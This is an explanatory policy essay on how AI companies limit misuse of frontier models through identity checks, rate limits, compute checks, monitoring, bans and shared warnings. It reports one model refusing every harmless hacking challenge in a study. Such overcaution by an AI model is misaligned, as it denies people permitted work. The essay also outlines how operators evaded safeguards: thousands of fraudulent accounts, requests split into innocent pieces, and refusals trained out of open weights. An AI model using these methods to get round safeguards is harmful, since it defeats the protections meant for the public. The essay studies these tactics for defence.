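In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI tried to make its tools more widely available to verified defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access since October and is open to security professionals on any paid plan.

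The newest Mythos model is still limited to vetted organisations. It costs from $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so approval is a much bigger obstacle than the price. Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 and the public model, Fable 5.1, as identical except that Mythos has looser safeguards. If that is right, the identity check determines which requests the model will accept, and classifiers have to protect the public version.

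Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for the company's life-science model.

The US government has also decided who can use a model. In June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of government-approved partners, as O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI agreed but said this should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. Nationality is also a crude test of trustworthiness, because it excludes a foreign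 hospital's security team while still allowing access to a criminal with an American passport.

### What the misuse cases show about these barriers

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's September report. The misuse cases in it involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, except for one case of illicit *distillation*, in which one company secretly trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Anthropic also says it found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos.

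Fable's classifiers probably explain this better than restricted release does, since Fable was available to the public. Anthropic says that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The public also had little time to misuse Fable. Anthropic withdrew it within days of its June launch and it was still offline on 26 June, so the public could have used it for little more than two of the nine months that the report covers.

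Restricted release better explains the lack of cases involving Mythos, but a model with so few users would produce few cases under any rules. Misuse by an approved user might also be hard to recognise, because authorised and unauthorised attacks on a system look much alike.

The report has plenty of evidence that banned operators come back. The research platform for life scientists was running again within days of its ban. Within weeks its developer was using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and its customers could still reach Claude through other companies.

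The distillation campaigns were much larger. The table shows four that Anthropic attributes to Chinese companies, with the averages worked out from its figures.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Use of Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 771,000 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
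| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |

Some of these accounts would have been hard to detect by request volume, because an account that makes six requests a day looks like an ordinary customer and is unlikely to trigger a check meant for suspicious ones. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The campaigns relied on false identities, resellers and stolen keys.

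Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in accusing them. But whoever was responsible, someone with enough money could replace accounts by the thousand, at least until the summer of 2026.

It is unclear how well identity checks work, either from how little misuse of the strongest models has been reported or from the size of these campaigns. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report, which favours persistent operators with large budgets. The report would leave out a small-time fraudster who gave up when asked for a passport, as well as an operator who passed the check and then avoided attention.

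Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the fraudulent accounts it had asked for identity documents. If it had asked few, the campaigns are a reason to check more people. But if it had asked many and most passed, the documents were too easy to fake, and checking more people would mainly burden honest users. It would help to know what share of flagged accounts pass the check, how often banned users return, and what a verified account sells for underground. That price is close to the replacement cost that the check is supposed to raise.

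### Giving agents an ID

An AI company can check an account to learn who its customer is, but that doesn't help a shop, a landlord or a stranger who gets a message from the customer's agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, much as a registration number identifies a particular aircraft and not just its model.

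People who deal with the agent could use the ID to look up information about it, such as whether it has passed a safety test or whom to contact if it malfunctions and needs to be shut down. If the agent causes harm, an investigator could start with the ID. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most worthwhile where AI systems can have large effects, such as when they make payments or contact people.

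An ID is only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for it. The company that runs the agent is the obvious candidate, because it knows which model is running and whose account pays for it. It could sign the ID digitally so that nobody could alter it undetected, and an independent body could certify the safety tests. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) also discusses tying an agent to the legal identity of a person or company. The shop wouldn't necessarily need to see the name, because the AI company could keep it and disclose it only to investigators with legal authority.

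The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose subjects include agent identity and security. NIST also asked for comments on how organisations could identify their agents, control what each may do and record its actions. This work mainly concerns businesses managing agents in their own systems. It should help a bank find out which of its agents moved money, but it isn't designed to identify a criminal's agent.

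A malicious operator could run an agent without an ID. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has no company to issue an ID and no reason to want one. IDs therefore restrain such an operator only if other people treat agents without them differently, for example by refusing their payments or limiting how many messages they can send. Visa's protocol already lets merchants recognise approved agents.

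Even then, the operator's agent could pretend to be a person, as an agent could on RentAHuman. To prevent this, websites would have to make users prove they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a trusted issuer give each person one credential, which would let a website confirm that the holder is a real person without learning who they are. An operator might pay people to lend their credentials, but would need a different person for each one.

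An ID can also point to the wrong person. If an operator runs an agent on a stolen API key, the ID would lead investigators to the key's owner, though this might help the owner discover the theft sooner. A valid ID also doesn't show whether an operator is deliberately misusing an agent. The studio behind the fake dating apps could have had a properly signed ID for each of its invented personas.

### Objections and what can be said for the checks

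Identity documents are sensitive, but leaked facial data is a bigger problem because people can't replace their faces. Anthropic's check makes a template of the user's facial geometry from a selfie. The Next Web points out that Illinois law treats such data as biometric and sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation of its consent rules. Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a case under that law.

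Anthropic answers that it asks for as little information as possible and does not train models on it. It says it doesn't copy the images to its own systems, and that Persona may use the data only for verification and preventing fraud. A breach at Persona could still expose the data. The Next Web reports that a security incident exposed roughly 2,500 files connected with Persona, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. The developer who complained on OpenAI's forum also feared that biometric data would be sold if a verification company went bankrupt. Companies could reduce both risks by deleting the images soon after the check and keeping only a code that lets them recognise the same document again.

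Checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In October, several Claude users said Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One of them lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, and had paid for his subscription two days earlier, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Others lived in Georgia and Armenia. Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not nationality, and some people with Chinese passports had passed the check. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not confirmed nationality as the cause. These are complaints from individuals, and some of the accounts may have broken other rules. Anthropic has an appeals process, but one user said his appeal had failed, and a letter to another did not explain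 which rule he had broken, which makes an appeal of little use.

Anonymity is a harder problem, because people tell chatbots things they would not say under their own names. A dissident may want help with an article, and an employee may want to know whether the boss is breaking the law. If the AI company has copies of their passports, a government can demand both their names and their conversations, and a court could force even an honest company with excellent security to hand them over.

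The best reply to this objection is to require identity checks only for dangerous capabilities, not for ordinary conversation. Forrester makes a similar distinction, comparing simple chatbot questions to web searches, which need no proof of identity. The trusted-access programmes mostly work this way, since a person who wants help with an article has no reason to apply. But checks on flagged accounts do not, because a false alarm can force someone to choose between staying anonymous and keeping the account.

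Tying checks to capabilities also has drawbacks. Independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, even though some of them find flaws that large companies miss. AI companies decide who counts as trustworthy, and established organisations will usually find it easier to convince them. The companies also have to know which capabilities are dangerous. That is fairly clear for breaking into networks, but the toxin research in Anthropic's biology cases could lead to either a medicine or a weapon.

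Forrester expects some users to move to companies without checks, or to run models themselves. The research platform had already turned to other companies' models for some requests. Pushing an operator to another model still helps if that model is much weaker, as it was for the virus researcher who was left with Anthropic's weakest models. The benefit will shrink as less restrictive companies catch up. Governments could require every AI company in their territory to check customers who want dangerous capabilities, but this wouldn't cover operators who run downloaded models, because they don't need an account.

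## Limits on computation, and models anyone can download

An operator who passes an identity check, or never has to take one, still can't buy unlimited computation from an AI company. Each company limits how fast a customer may use its models and how much the customer may spend each month. These limits are generous, and they don't apply to someone who runs a downloaded model.

### What an account allows

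OpenAI's *Rate limits* and Anthropic's *Rate limits* set out the standard terms for customers who connect their own software to a model. The token limits in the table are for OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable.

| Tier | How a customer reaches it | Monthly cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 of credit bought in total | $500 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of credit | $5,000 | 4 million |
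| OpenAI Grow | $500 of credit | $200,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and good standing | $500 | 500,000 read, 100,000 written |
| Anthropic Build | The same | $1,000 | 1.5 million read, 300,000 written |
| Anthropic Scale | The same | $200,000 | 4 million read, 800,000 written |

On the hardest simulated network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run, or about $11 an hour. At that price, $500 pays for about 46 agent-hours, or almost three such runs, and $200,000 pays for about 18,300 agent-hours, or roughly 1,190 runs. The larger budget would keep 25 agents working day and night for a month. These figures show how much work the caps allow, not how many attacks would succeed.

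An account usually reaches its monthly spending cap long before the per-minute token limit matters. At 1 million tokens a minute, an account could use 43.2 billion tokens in 30 days, enough for 864 attempts of 50 million tokens each. In early 2026, AISI paid about $10 on average for attempts with that token limit, so the $500 cap would allow only about 50.

A dollar cap also weakens as prices fall. With the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, $500 would have paid for only one successful run. AISI expects falling prices to make large token budgets more widely available.

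Quotas work best when accounts are expensive to replace, but OpenAI's tiers add little to the expense. A customer reaches the top tier after buying $500 of credit. A malicious operator can spend that credit on computation, and wastes little of it unless OpenAI bans the account early.

Anthropic relies more on time. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase moves a customer up a tier. A banned operator who starts again therefore loses the higher limits and can't simply buy them back. But customers who use at least half of their current limits can ask for higher ones, and a stolen key comes with its owner's limits.

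Operators with many accounts can keep each one far below its rate limit. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged about 860 exchanges a day each at the peak, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier for developers allows at least 1,000 requests a minute.

### Which limits target misuse

Both companies give misuse as one reason for their limits. OpenAI's example is a customer who floods the service with requests to overload it. The limit does much less to stop a customer who quietly uses the model to attack somebody else. OpenAI's other reasons are fair access and managing the load on its computers.

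Anthropic's lower limits for new customers are more clearly a safeguard. Organisations with little history may start below the standard tiers, and Anthropic describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. OpenAI advises businesses that build on its models to cap each user's activity and to consider manually reviewing anyone who exceeds the cap. A reviewer may notice a harmful purpose that isn't visible in token counts.

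Customers can set their own spending limits too. At OpenAI, a spending alert sends a message but lets work continue, while a hard limit blocks further requests. Like the spending cap in a mandate, neither restrains an operator who controls the account.

Price and hardware shortages restrict everybody, whatever their purpose. OpenAI rejects requests when a model is overloaded, and asks customers who use a million tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Large customers can pay for more predictable capacity, so a shortage may delay a poor operator more than a rich one.

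### Checks by companies that rent out hardware

An operator can avoid the AI companies' limits by renting hardware and running a model on it. The company that owns the hardware could check the customer instead. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require such checks for the largest projects.

Under the proposed scheme, the hardware company would identify the customer and its real owners, ask what the computation was for, and report high-risk customers to the government. The checks would start at roughly the amount of computation that went into GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The company could calculate how much computation each customer used from the chip hours it already bills for, without reading anyone's data.

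Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a hardware company can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't take back a chip once it has gone abroad. They also expected evasion, since AI developers could split their projects to stay below a threshold, as some customers split their payments when US banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Hardware companies could compare records to detect this, but competition law may restrict what they can share.

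Enforcement also matters. American banks largely ignored the reporting rules for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account (text reproduced by Justia, 2024). The companies would also have to report foreigners they knew were training large models that could help with cyberattacks (National Law Review). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that other industries already have similar rules.

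The department does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The entry relies on a copy from March 2025, but there is no sign of a final rule since then.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

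The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million in "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip rated at just under 16,000.

Congress is considering other measures. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access to restricted technology, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026). In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

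### Why these checks would miss most operators

A threshold for training large models would almost certainly miss an operator who only runs one. Egan and Heim deliberately left running models out of their proposal, but including it would have made little difference at that threshold. A run of 100 million tokens with one open-weight model cost AISI about $46, so an operator could pay for more than a million runs before spending $50 million. The comparison is rough, because a dollar buys more computation now than when OpenAI trained GPT-4, but few operators would come near the threshold.

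The November rule covers computing power for running models as well as training them, but its threshold is also far above what most operators need. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), each taking up one byte, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Sixteen chips, about a fiftieth of the threshold, would leave some memory for running the model. The rule also doesn't cover customers from most countries, including the United States.

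The identity check proposed in 2024 would have been more useful here, because it applied to foreign customers whatever they used the hardware for. It still would not have covered American customers.

Some harmful training also takes very little computation. The Russian drone team's system for recognising targets almost certainly took a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a large language model. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss small specialised models, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

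Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that hardware companies should have legal duties related to the use of AI as well as its development. It is less clear what those duties could achieve against a small operator. The hardware company knows how many chips a customer rents, for how long and how they are connected, but these details look much the same for a fraudster and an honest business. Some companies design their services so that they can't see customers' data. Egan and Heim warn that a threshold low enough to catch every AI model would produce too much information to be useful.

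### How good and how cheap open-weight models are

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without an account at the company that made it. In late 2026, the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones, probably by months rather than years. On one of AISI's simulated networks, a very cheap open-weight model was at least seven months behind Anthropic's models.

A seven-month lag is substantial when models improve this fast. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model seven months behind could complete tasks a little over a third as long. With 50 million tokens per task, the recent trend was about 60% steeper, so a model seven months behind could complete tasks only about a fifth as long.

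A patient operator can wait for the next release, and some operators don't need the best model. When a stronger model refuses a criminal's request, a weaker one that complies is more useful. In Kassianik and colleagues' hacking tests, an inexpensive open-weight model solved most of the challenges that Claude Fable 5 refused to attempt.

AISI's $46 runs show that computation can be cheap, but private use can cost much more because the operator has to pay for enough hardware to hold the whole model. At an invented price of $3 an hour for each of the 16 chips in the earlier example, the operator would pay about $35,000 a month, even when the agents were idle. That would cover more than 700 of AISI's runs. Private use is therefore expensive for a small operator, but not for one who can keep the hardware busy. Small models can run on a single good computer, though they are less capable.

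### Which barriers disappear

When an operator runs a model privately, there is no AI account to verify, limit or close. No outside classifier screens the requests, and no AI company keeps a log that could later reveal the plan. The developer may have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

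Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because this is cheaper and easier than running the models themselves. The host can ask for identification, examine requests and ban customers. How much protection this gives depends on the host, and a malicious operator can choose among several.

Barriers outside the AI industry remain, including payment controls and the need for materials and practical skill. An operator who rents hardware leaves a payment record. Setting up and running a large model takes technical skill, although the operator can hire someone or get help from another model.

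### Evidence of malicious use

Public evidence about malicious use of open-weight models is limited, partly because no company can see all of it. Even the surveillance platform in Mali, which ran on local models, came to Anthropic's attention through an account on Claude.

Other evidence suggests that open-weight models had not yet replaced closed ones for most criminals. Hughes and colleagues found that AI companies' safeguards limited cybercrime in early 2026, which would have been unlikely if criminals had had a good substitute without safeguards. Thieves also go to some trouble to steal keys for closed models, though they may partly want to avoid paying for computation. This evidence is quickly becoming outdated, since criminals can now download much better models than at the start of the year.

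The banned life-science platform switched to other companies' models, which shows how easily a customer can change providers. Those models may not have been open-weight, but a capable enough open-weight model would have served the same purpose.

### The case for and against open release

The main argument against releasing a very capable model's weights is that the decision is permanent. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can add a classifier, restrict access or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model has to foresee how people will misuse it, because later corrections reach only those who choose to install them. Also, if even one developer releases such a model, malicious operators can get it however cautious the other developers are.

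But withdrawing a model also harms honest users. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept using it when Anthropic took Fable offline in June, and would not have to send patient records or details of its security weaknesses to another company. Independent researchers who can't get into a trusted-access programme can use open-weight models to look for flaws and study attacks.

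Open weights help safety research too, because outsiders can examine and alter a model without its developer's permission. They also let many companies offer the same model, which prevents a few developers from deciding who may use AI and keeps prices down for everyone, including malicious operators.

Whether releasing a model does more good than harm depends on what it adds to what people can already download. Releasing a model that is slightly better at ordinary programming changes little for criminals and may help many businesses. The case for release is much weaker for a model that could help a beginner cause an epidemic, because an attacker can download the model faster than defenders can use it to make vaccines. Hacking is somewhere in between, because defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses, but many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

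US export policy currently leaves this judgment mostly to developers. The November rule tightened control over chips and remote access to them, but it also formally removed a category for controlling certain AI model weights. That category was part of an earlier rule that the government had never enforced. While closed models stay ahead, their developers can warn of new dangers some months before anyone can download a model with the same abilities, but the warning is useful only if defenders act on it in time.

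## Monitoring, bans and shared warnings

When an operator uses an AI company's own service, the company can examine the operator's requests. The first check is the model, which may refuse to help, and the last is a warning to other companies or the police. Later checks cover more of the operator's activity, but they are slower and their mistakes do more damage to innocent customers.

### Checks on a single request

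A model judges a request by the conversation it belongs to, which works best when the request is openly malicious. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts to develop spyware to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine in ten of the openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the operator sent the work in pieces that each looked innocent.

Even a high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If each malicious request has a one-in-ten chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, an operator who makes ten requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. But the operator would also leave about nine refusals on record, a strong warning sign if the company counts them.

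A mistaken refusal usually delays a user by only a few minutes, because they can explain what they want or ask another model. It causes more trouble when honest work resembles an attack. For example, Claude Fable 5 refused all of Kassianik and colleagues' harmless hacking challenges.

A company can add a classifier without retraining the model, or make it stricter for a stronger model. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. But classifiers are often developed after a known case of misuse. Anthropic, for example, began developing one for data extortion after the 2025 extortion campaign.

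Like the model, a classifier that checks only one exchange can recognise a dangerous subject more easily than a dangerous purpose. Anthropic's biology classifier let most of the toxin research through for this reason. A false alarm blocks a useful answer, and it can also stop an agent halfway through a long job when nobody is there to explain what the job is for.

### When every request is ordinary

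A harmful project can consist entirely of requests that honest people make every day, such as the Russian buyer's enquiries about prices and suppliers. A company can sometimes recognise such a project by looking at the requests together.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malicious project needs help with five ordinary subjects, and that one in ten honest accounts asks about each. Among a million accounts, about 100,000 honest ones would ask about any given subject. If their interests were independent, only about ten would ask about all five, so the combination would be a very good clue. It is a weaker clue in practice because interests are related. A firm that makes drones for surveying farmland needs help with navigation, cameras and motors, just as a weapons team does. The clue disappears if the operator divides the subjects among five accounts and the company doesn't connect them.

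Account analysis therefore also looks at how customers behave. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but every batch of fake news had the same unusual format, and Anthropic has built detections around that pattern. In another case, about 70 news websites appeared to be independent local newsrooms, with invented journalists and matching social media accounts. Anthropic traced them to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. An AI company can see such connections more easily than a reader can, because the articles for all the sites pass through the same service.

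When an operation uses several companies' models, each company sees only its own part. The dating-app studio, for example, used other companies' models to suggest replies to its workers and for its profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian group that used ChatGPT to write instructions for making videos, apparently to give to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, alongside older tools such as websites and social media accounts.

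### Most alarms are false

AI companies have the same problem with false alarms as banks, because so few of their customers are malicious. In an illustrative case, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. Reviewers then check every flagged account, recognise 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly ban 1% of the honest ones.

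| Stage | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts |
|---|---|---|
| On the service | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Banned after review | 81 | about 10 |

Of the roughly 1,090 accounts that the detector flags, only about one in 12 is malicious. If the company banned them all automatically, it would remove 11 honest customers for each malicious one. With human review, about nine in ten bans fall on malicious accounts, but 19 of the 100 malicious accounts remain. At an hour per account, the review would take one person about 27 weeks of full-time work.

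A more sensitive detector might catch 99% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. The company would find nine more malicious accounts but get about 9,000 more false alarms. It may do better to closely monitor only the customers who use dangerous capabilities, because there are fewer of them and a larger share may be malicious. But the detector would probably make mistakes more often in that group, because a security professional's requests look much more like a hacker's than an ordinary customer's do.

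The company can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal could lead to closer monitoring or an identity check, with a ban only after a person has reviewed the account. This spares honest customers the worst consequences of a false alarm, but it gives a malicious operator more time.

### What investigators add

Investigators can use information that never appears in a request, such as company records, news reports and the operator's public profiles. Anthropic found the unauthorised platform for life scientists because its staff investigated a grant application that the biology classifier had blocked. The block and the first bans came in May 2026, so this investigation took less than a month.

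Investigators can't always tell who an operator works for. Anthropic has only "low confidence" in its view that the person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. A wrong conclusion could damage an innocent company or expose someone to retaliation. Reaching any conclusion also requires an employee to read conversations that the customer may have thought were private.

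A person who uses AI to commit fraud may also be a victim. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation frauds. Some users kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape. OpenAI couldn't establish each person's circumstances, but criminal groups in the region are known to trap workers and force them to commit fraud. An automatic system would classify these users as fraudsters and miss signs that some need help, which an investigator might notice.

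### Bans and warnings

A ban cuts off the accounts the company has found, but the operator may have other accounts that the company hasn't linked to them, or may return under a new identity. Anthropic tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against them together. This is more thorough than closing accounts one by one, but the operation may continue while investigators trace its accounts. If a ban is mistaken, an honest customer can lose their saved work, or a business that built its product on the model may have to stop operating.

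Warnings help with the parts of an operation that a single company can't see, and several recent cases began with a warning. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the Cambodian network. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after a ban. Anthropic then found a political operation in Kenya that was posting batches of 50 messages as if they came from ordinary citizens. A tip from INPACT, whose All Eyes on Wagner project investigates Russian influence, led Anthropic to a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic.

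Companies exchange information such as account names, web addresses and descriptions of behaviour. Anthropic published some details of the dating-app fraud, but privately told Apple and Google how the studio had got past their app store reviews. Publishing everything would have helped more defenders but also taught other fraudsters the method.

A warning is useful only if the company that receives it acts on it, and the cases in these reports depended on voluntary cooperation. AI companies also compete with each other, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about failures. A false warning can do more harm than a false ban, because the person accused may lose access to several services and not know where the accusation started. If the warning goes to the police, they may investigate an innocent person. Companies could reduce this risk by sending their evidence along with their conclusion,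 and by telling recipients when they correct a mistake.

### How quickly the companies act

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish misuse reports, but readers can't use them to tell which company is best at catching operators, because the cases are hand-picked and none of the reports gives a typical time from first misuse to ban. The table compares some of the cases with at least partial information.

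| Case | How it came to light | How far it had got |
|---|---|---|
| Cambodian scam network (OpenAI) | Lead from WhatsApp | Possibly hundreds of targets |
| Kenyan political posts (Anthropic) | Tip from OpenAI | No sign of reaching real people |
| Radio operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | Tip from INPACT | Daily broadcasts |
| About 70 fake news sites (Anthropic) | Continuing investigations in the region | At least 8,913 articles, with little engagement |
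| Alibaba's copying of Claude (Anthropic) | Not stated | More than 151 million exchanges from May to July 2026 |

Some delays can be roughly estimated. By 11 September 2025, the fake news sites were publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. The report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, so this one probably ran for at least 11 weeks. Anthropic says it acted "early", which is fair if it means before the sites had built an audience, but the operator had already published thousands of articles. The Russian drone team started in mid-May 2026 and had lost its accounts by the end of August, so it had access for at most about 15 weeks.

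An operation in OpenAI's latest report, from October 2026, lasted longer. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an Iranian group that offered articles to real publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. These dates suggest that the group had plenty of time to operate, though they don't show when it began using ChatGPT.

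The same report covers a Russian operation in Latin America that set up a fake research centre and hired local people who seem not to have known who they were working for. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A detector that looked only for propaganda could easily have missed them.

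OpenAI rated the Russian operation five out of six for how far it had spread, the highest rating it has given so far. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence operations on a six-point scale. The radio operation got a four, three others got a three, three got a two, and one got a one. State broadcasters and established publications already have audiences, so an operation that gets into them can spread widely however quickly an AI company reacts. The lower ratings are therefore not enough to conclude that Anthropic acts sooner.

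Google also investigates break-ins, so it can learn about misuse from the victim's side, even if the attacker used another company's model. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini, Google's AI model, with work by Mandiant, its business that responds to breaches. The tracker's November edition (2026) likewise covers other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

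In May, Google reported finding an attack that relied on a previously unknown software flaw and on code it believed was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". If so, Google stopped the harm before it started, which a ban after the attack could not have done. Google also has a commercial interest, since *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which announced its November findings, promotes a security product based on Gemini.

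In its section on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as banning every account it could link to the operator, "which shut down the whole operation". But the group in Yemen still had software that works without Claude. In all these reports, the word "disrupted" is therefore good evidence that the company closed some accounts, but weaker evidence that the operator stopped.

### Privacy and services that keep no records

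A company can't study an account's history after deleting it. Suppose a harmful project leaves one warning sign every three weeks for six months. If the company keeps records for 30 days, its staff can never see more than two of the roughly nine signs at once. Keeping records longer would make the pattern clearer, but it would also leave more data for a thief to steal or a government to demand.

Some business customers arrange for an AI company to keep none of their requests or answers, which the industry calls *zero data retention*. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. Software can still check each exchange as it happens, but nobody can go back later to look for patterns across exchanges.

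The research platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its customers were asking. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, which presumably helped Anthropic work out what the platform was for. After the bans, the platform's customers could still reach Claude through partners that kept no records. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its strongest biological capabilities requires retaining some data as well as vetting users.

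Companies could limit the loss of privacy by keeping only flagged exchanges, or by recording the general subject of a request without its text. They could also require records only for dangerous capabilities. A hospital could then summarise patients' notes without leaving a copy, but would have to accept some records if it wanted help with research on dangerous viruses. Companies that made these compromises would still miss a project whose requests never triggered a flag.

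Monitoring can also reach people who don't know they are using the company's model. Anthropic says the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and that Xiaomi ran its customers' past conversations through it. While investigating, Anthropic found hundreds of people's names, email addresses and company data, as well as surveillance footage of someone in Chengdu and working passwords for a Russian government database. None of these customers had agreed to Anthropic's terms. The discovery was useful for security, but it shows how much private information an AI company can come across while looking for misuse.

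### What companies must report

AI companies have much narrower reporting duties than banks. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as those that lead to a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

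Neither law creates a general duty for companies to report customers they merely suspect. Most of the fraud, propaganda and surveillance described in the companies' reports would probably fall outside both laws. Anthropic says it shared information with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision largely to the company.

A wider duty would make warnings less dependent on a company's goodwill. It would also give the authorities evidence from several companies, which they could combine as they do with banks' reports. But if the law penalised companies only for reporting too little, they would have good reason to report every alarm. In the earlier example, the police would receive about 1,090 names, of which about 1,000 belonged to honest customers. A duty to report only serious harm, and only after human review, would put far fewer innocent people under suspicion. The review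 would delay reports, so companies would need a way to report an immediate threat to life at once.

### What a ban cannot undo

A company can close an account, but it can't take back what the operator has already received, such as the software for Mali's surveillance system. It also can't recover stolen records. People whose health data ended up on the French-speaking hacktivist's search site can't change their medical histories as they would a password.

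According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Bans can stop Alibaba from collecting more answers, but they don't remove what the models have already learned. A model trained this way doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's research found that it can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects.

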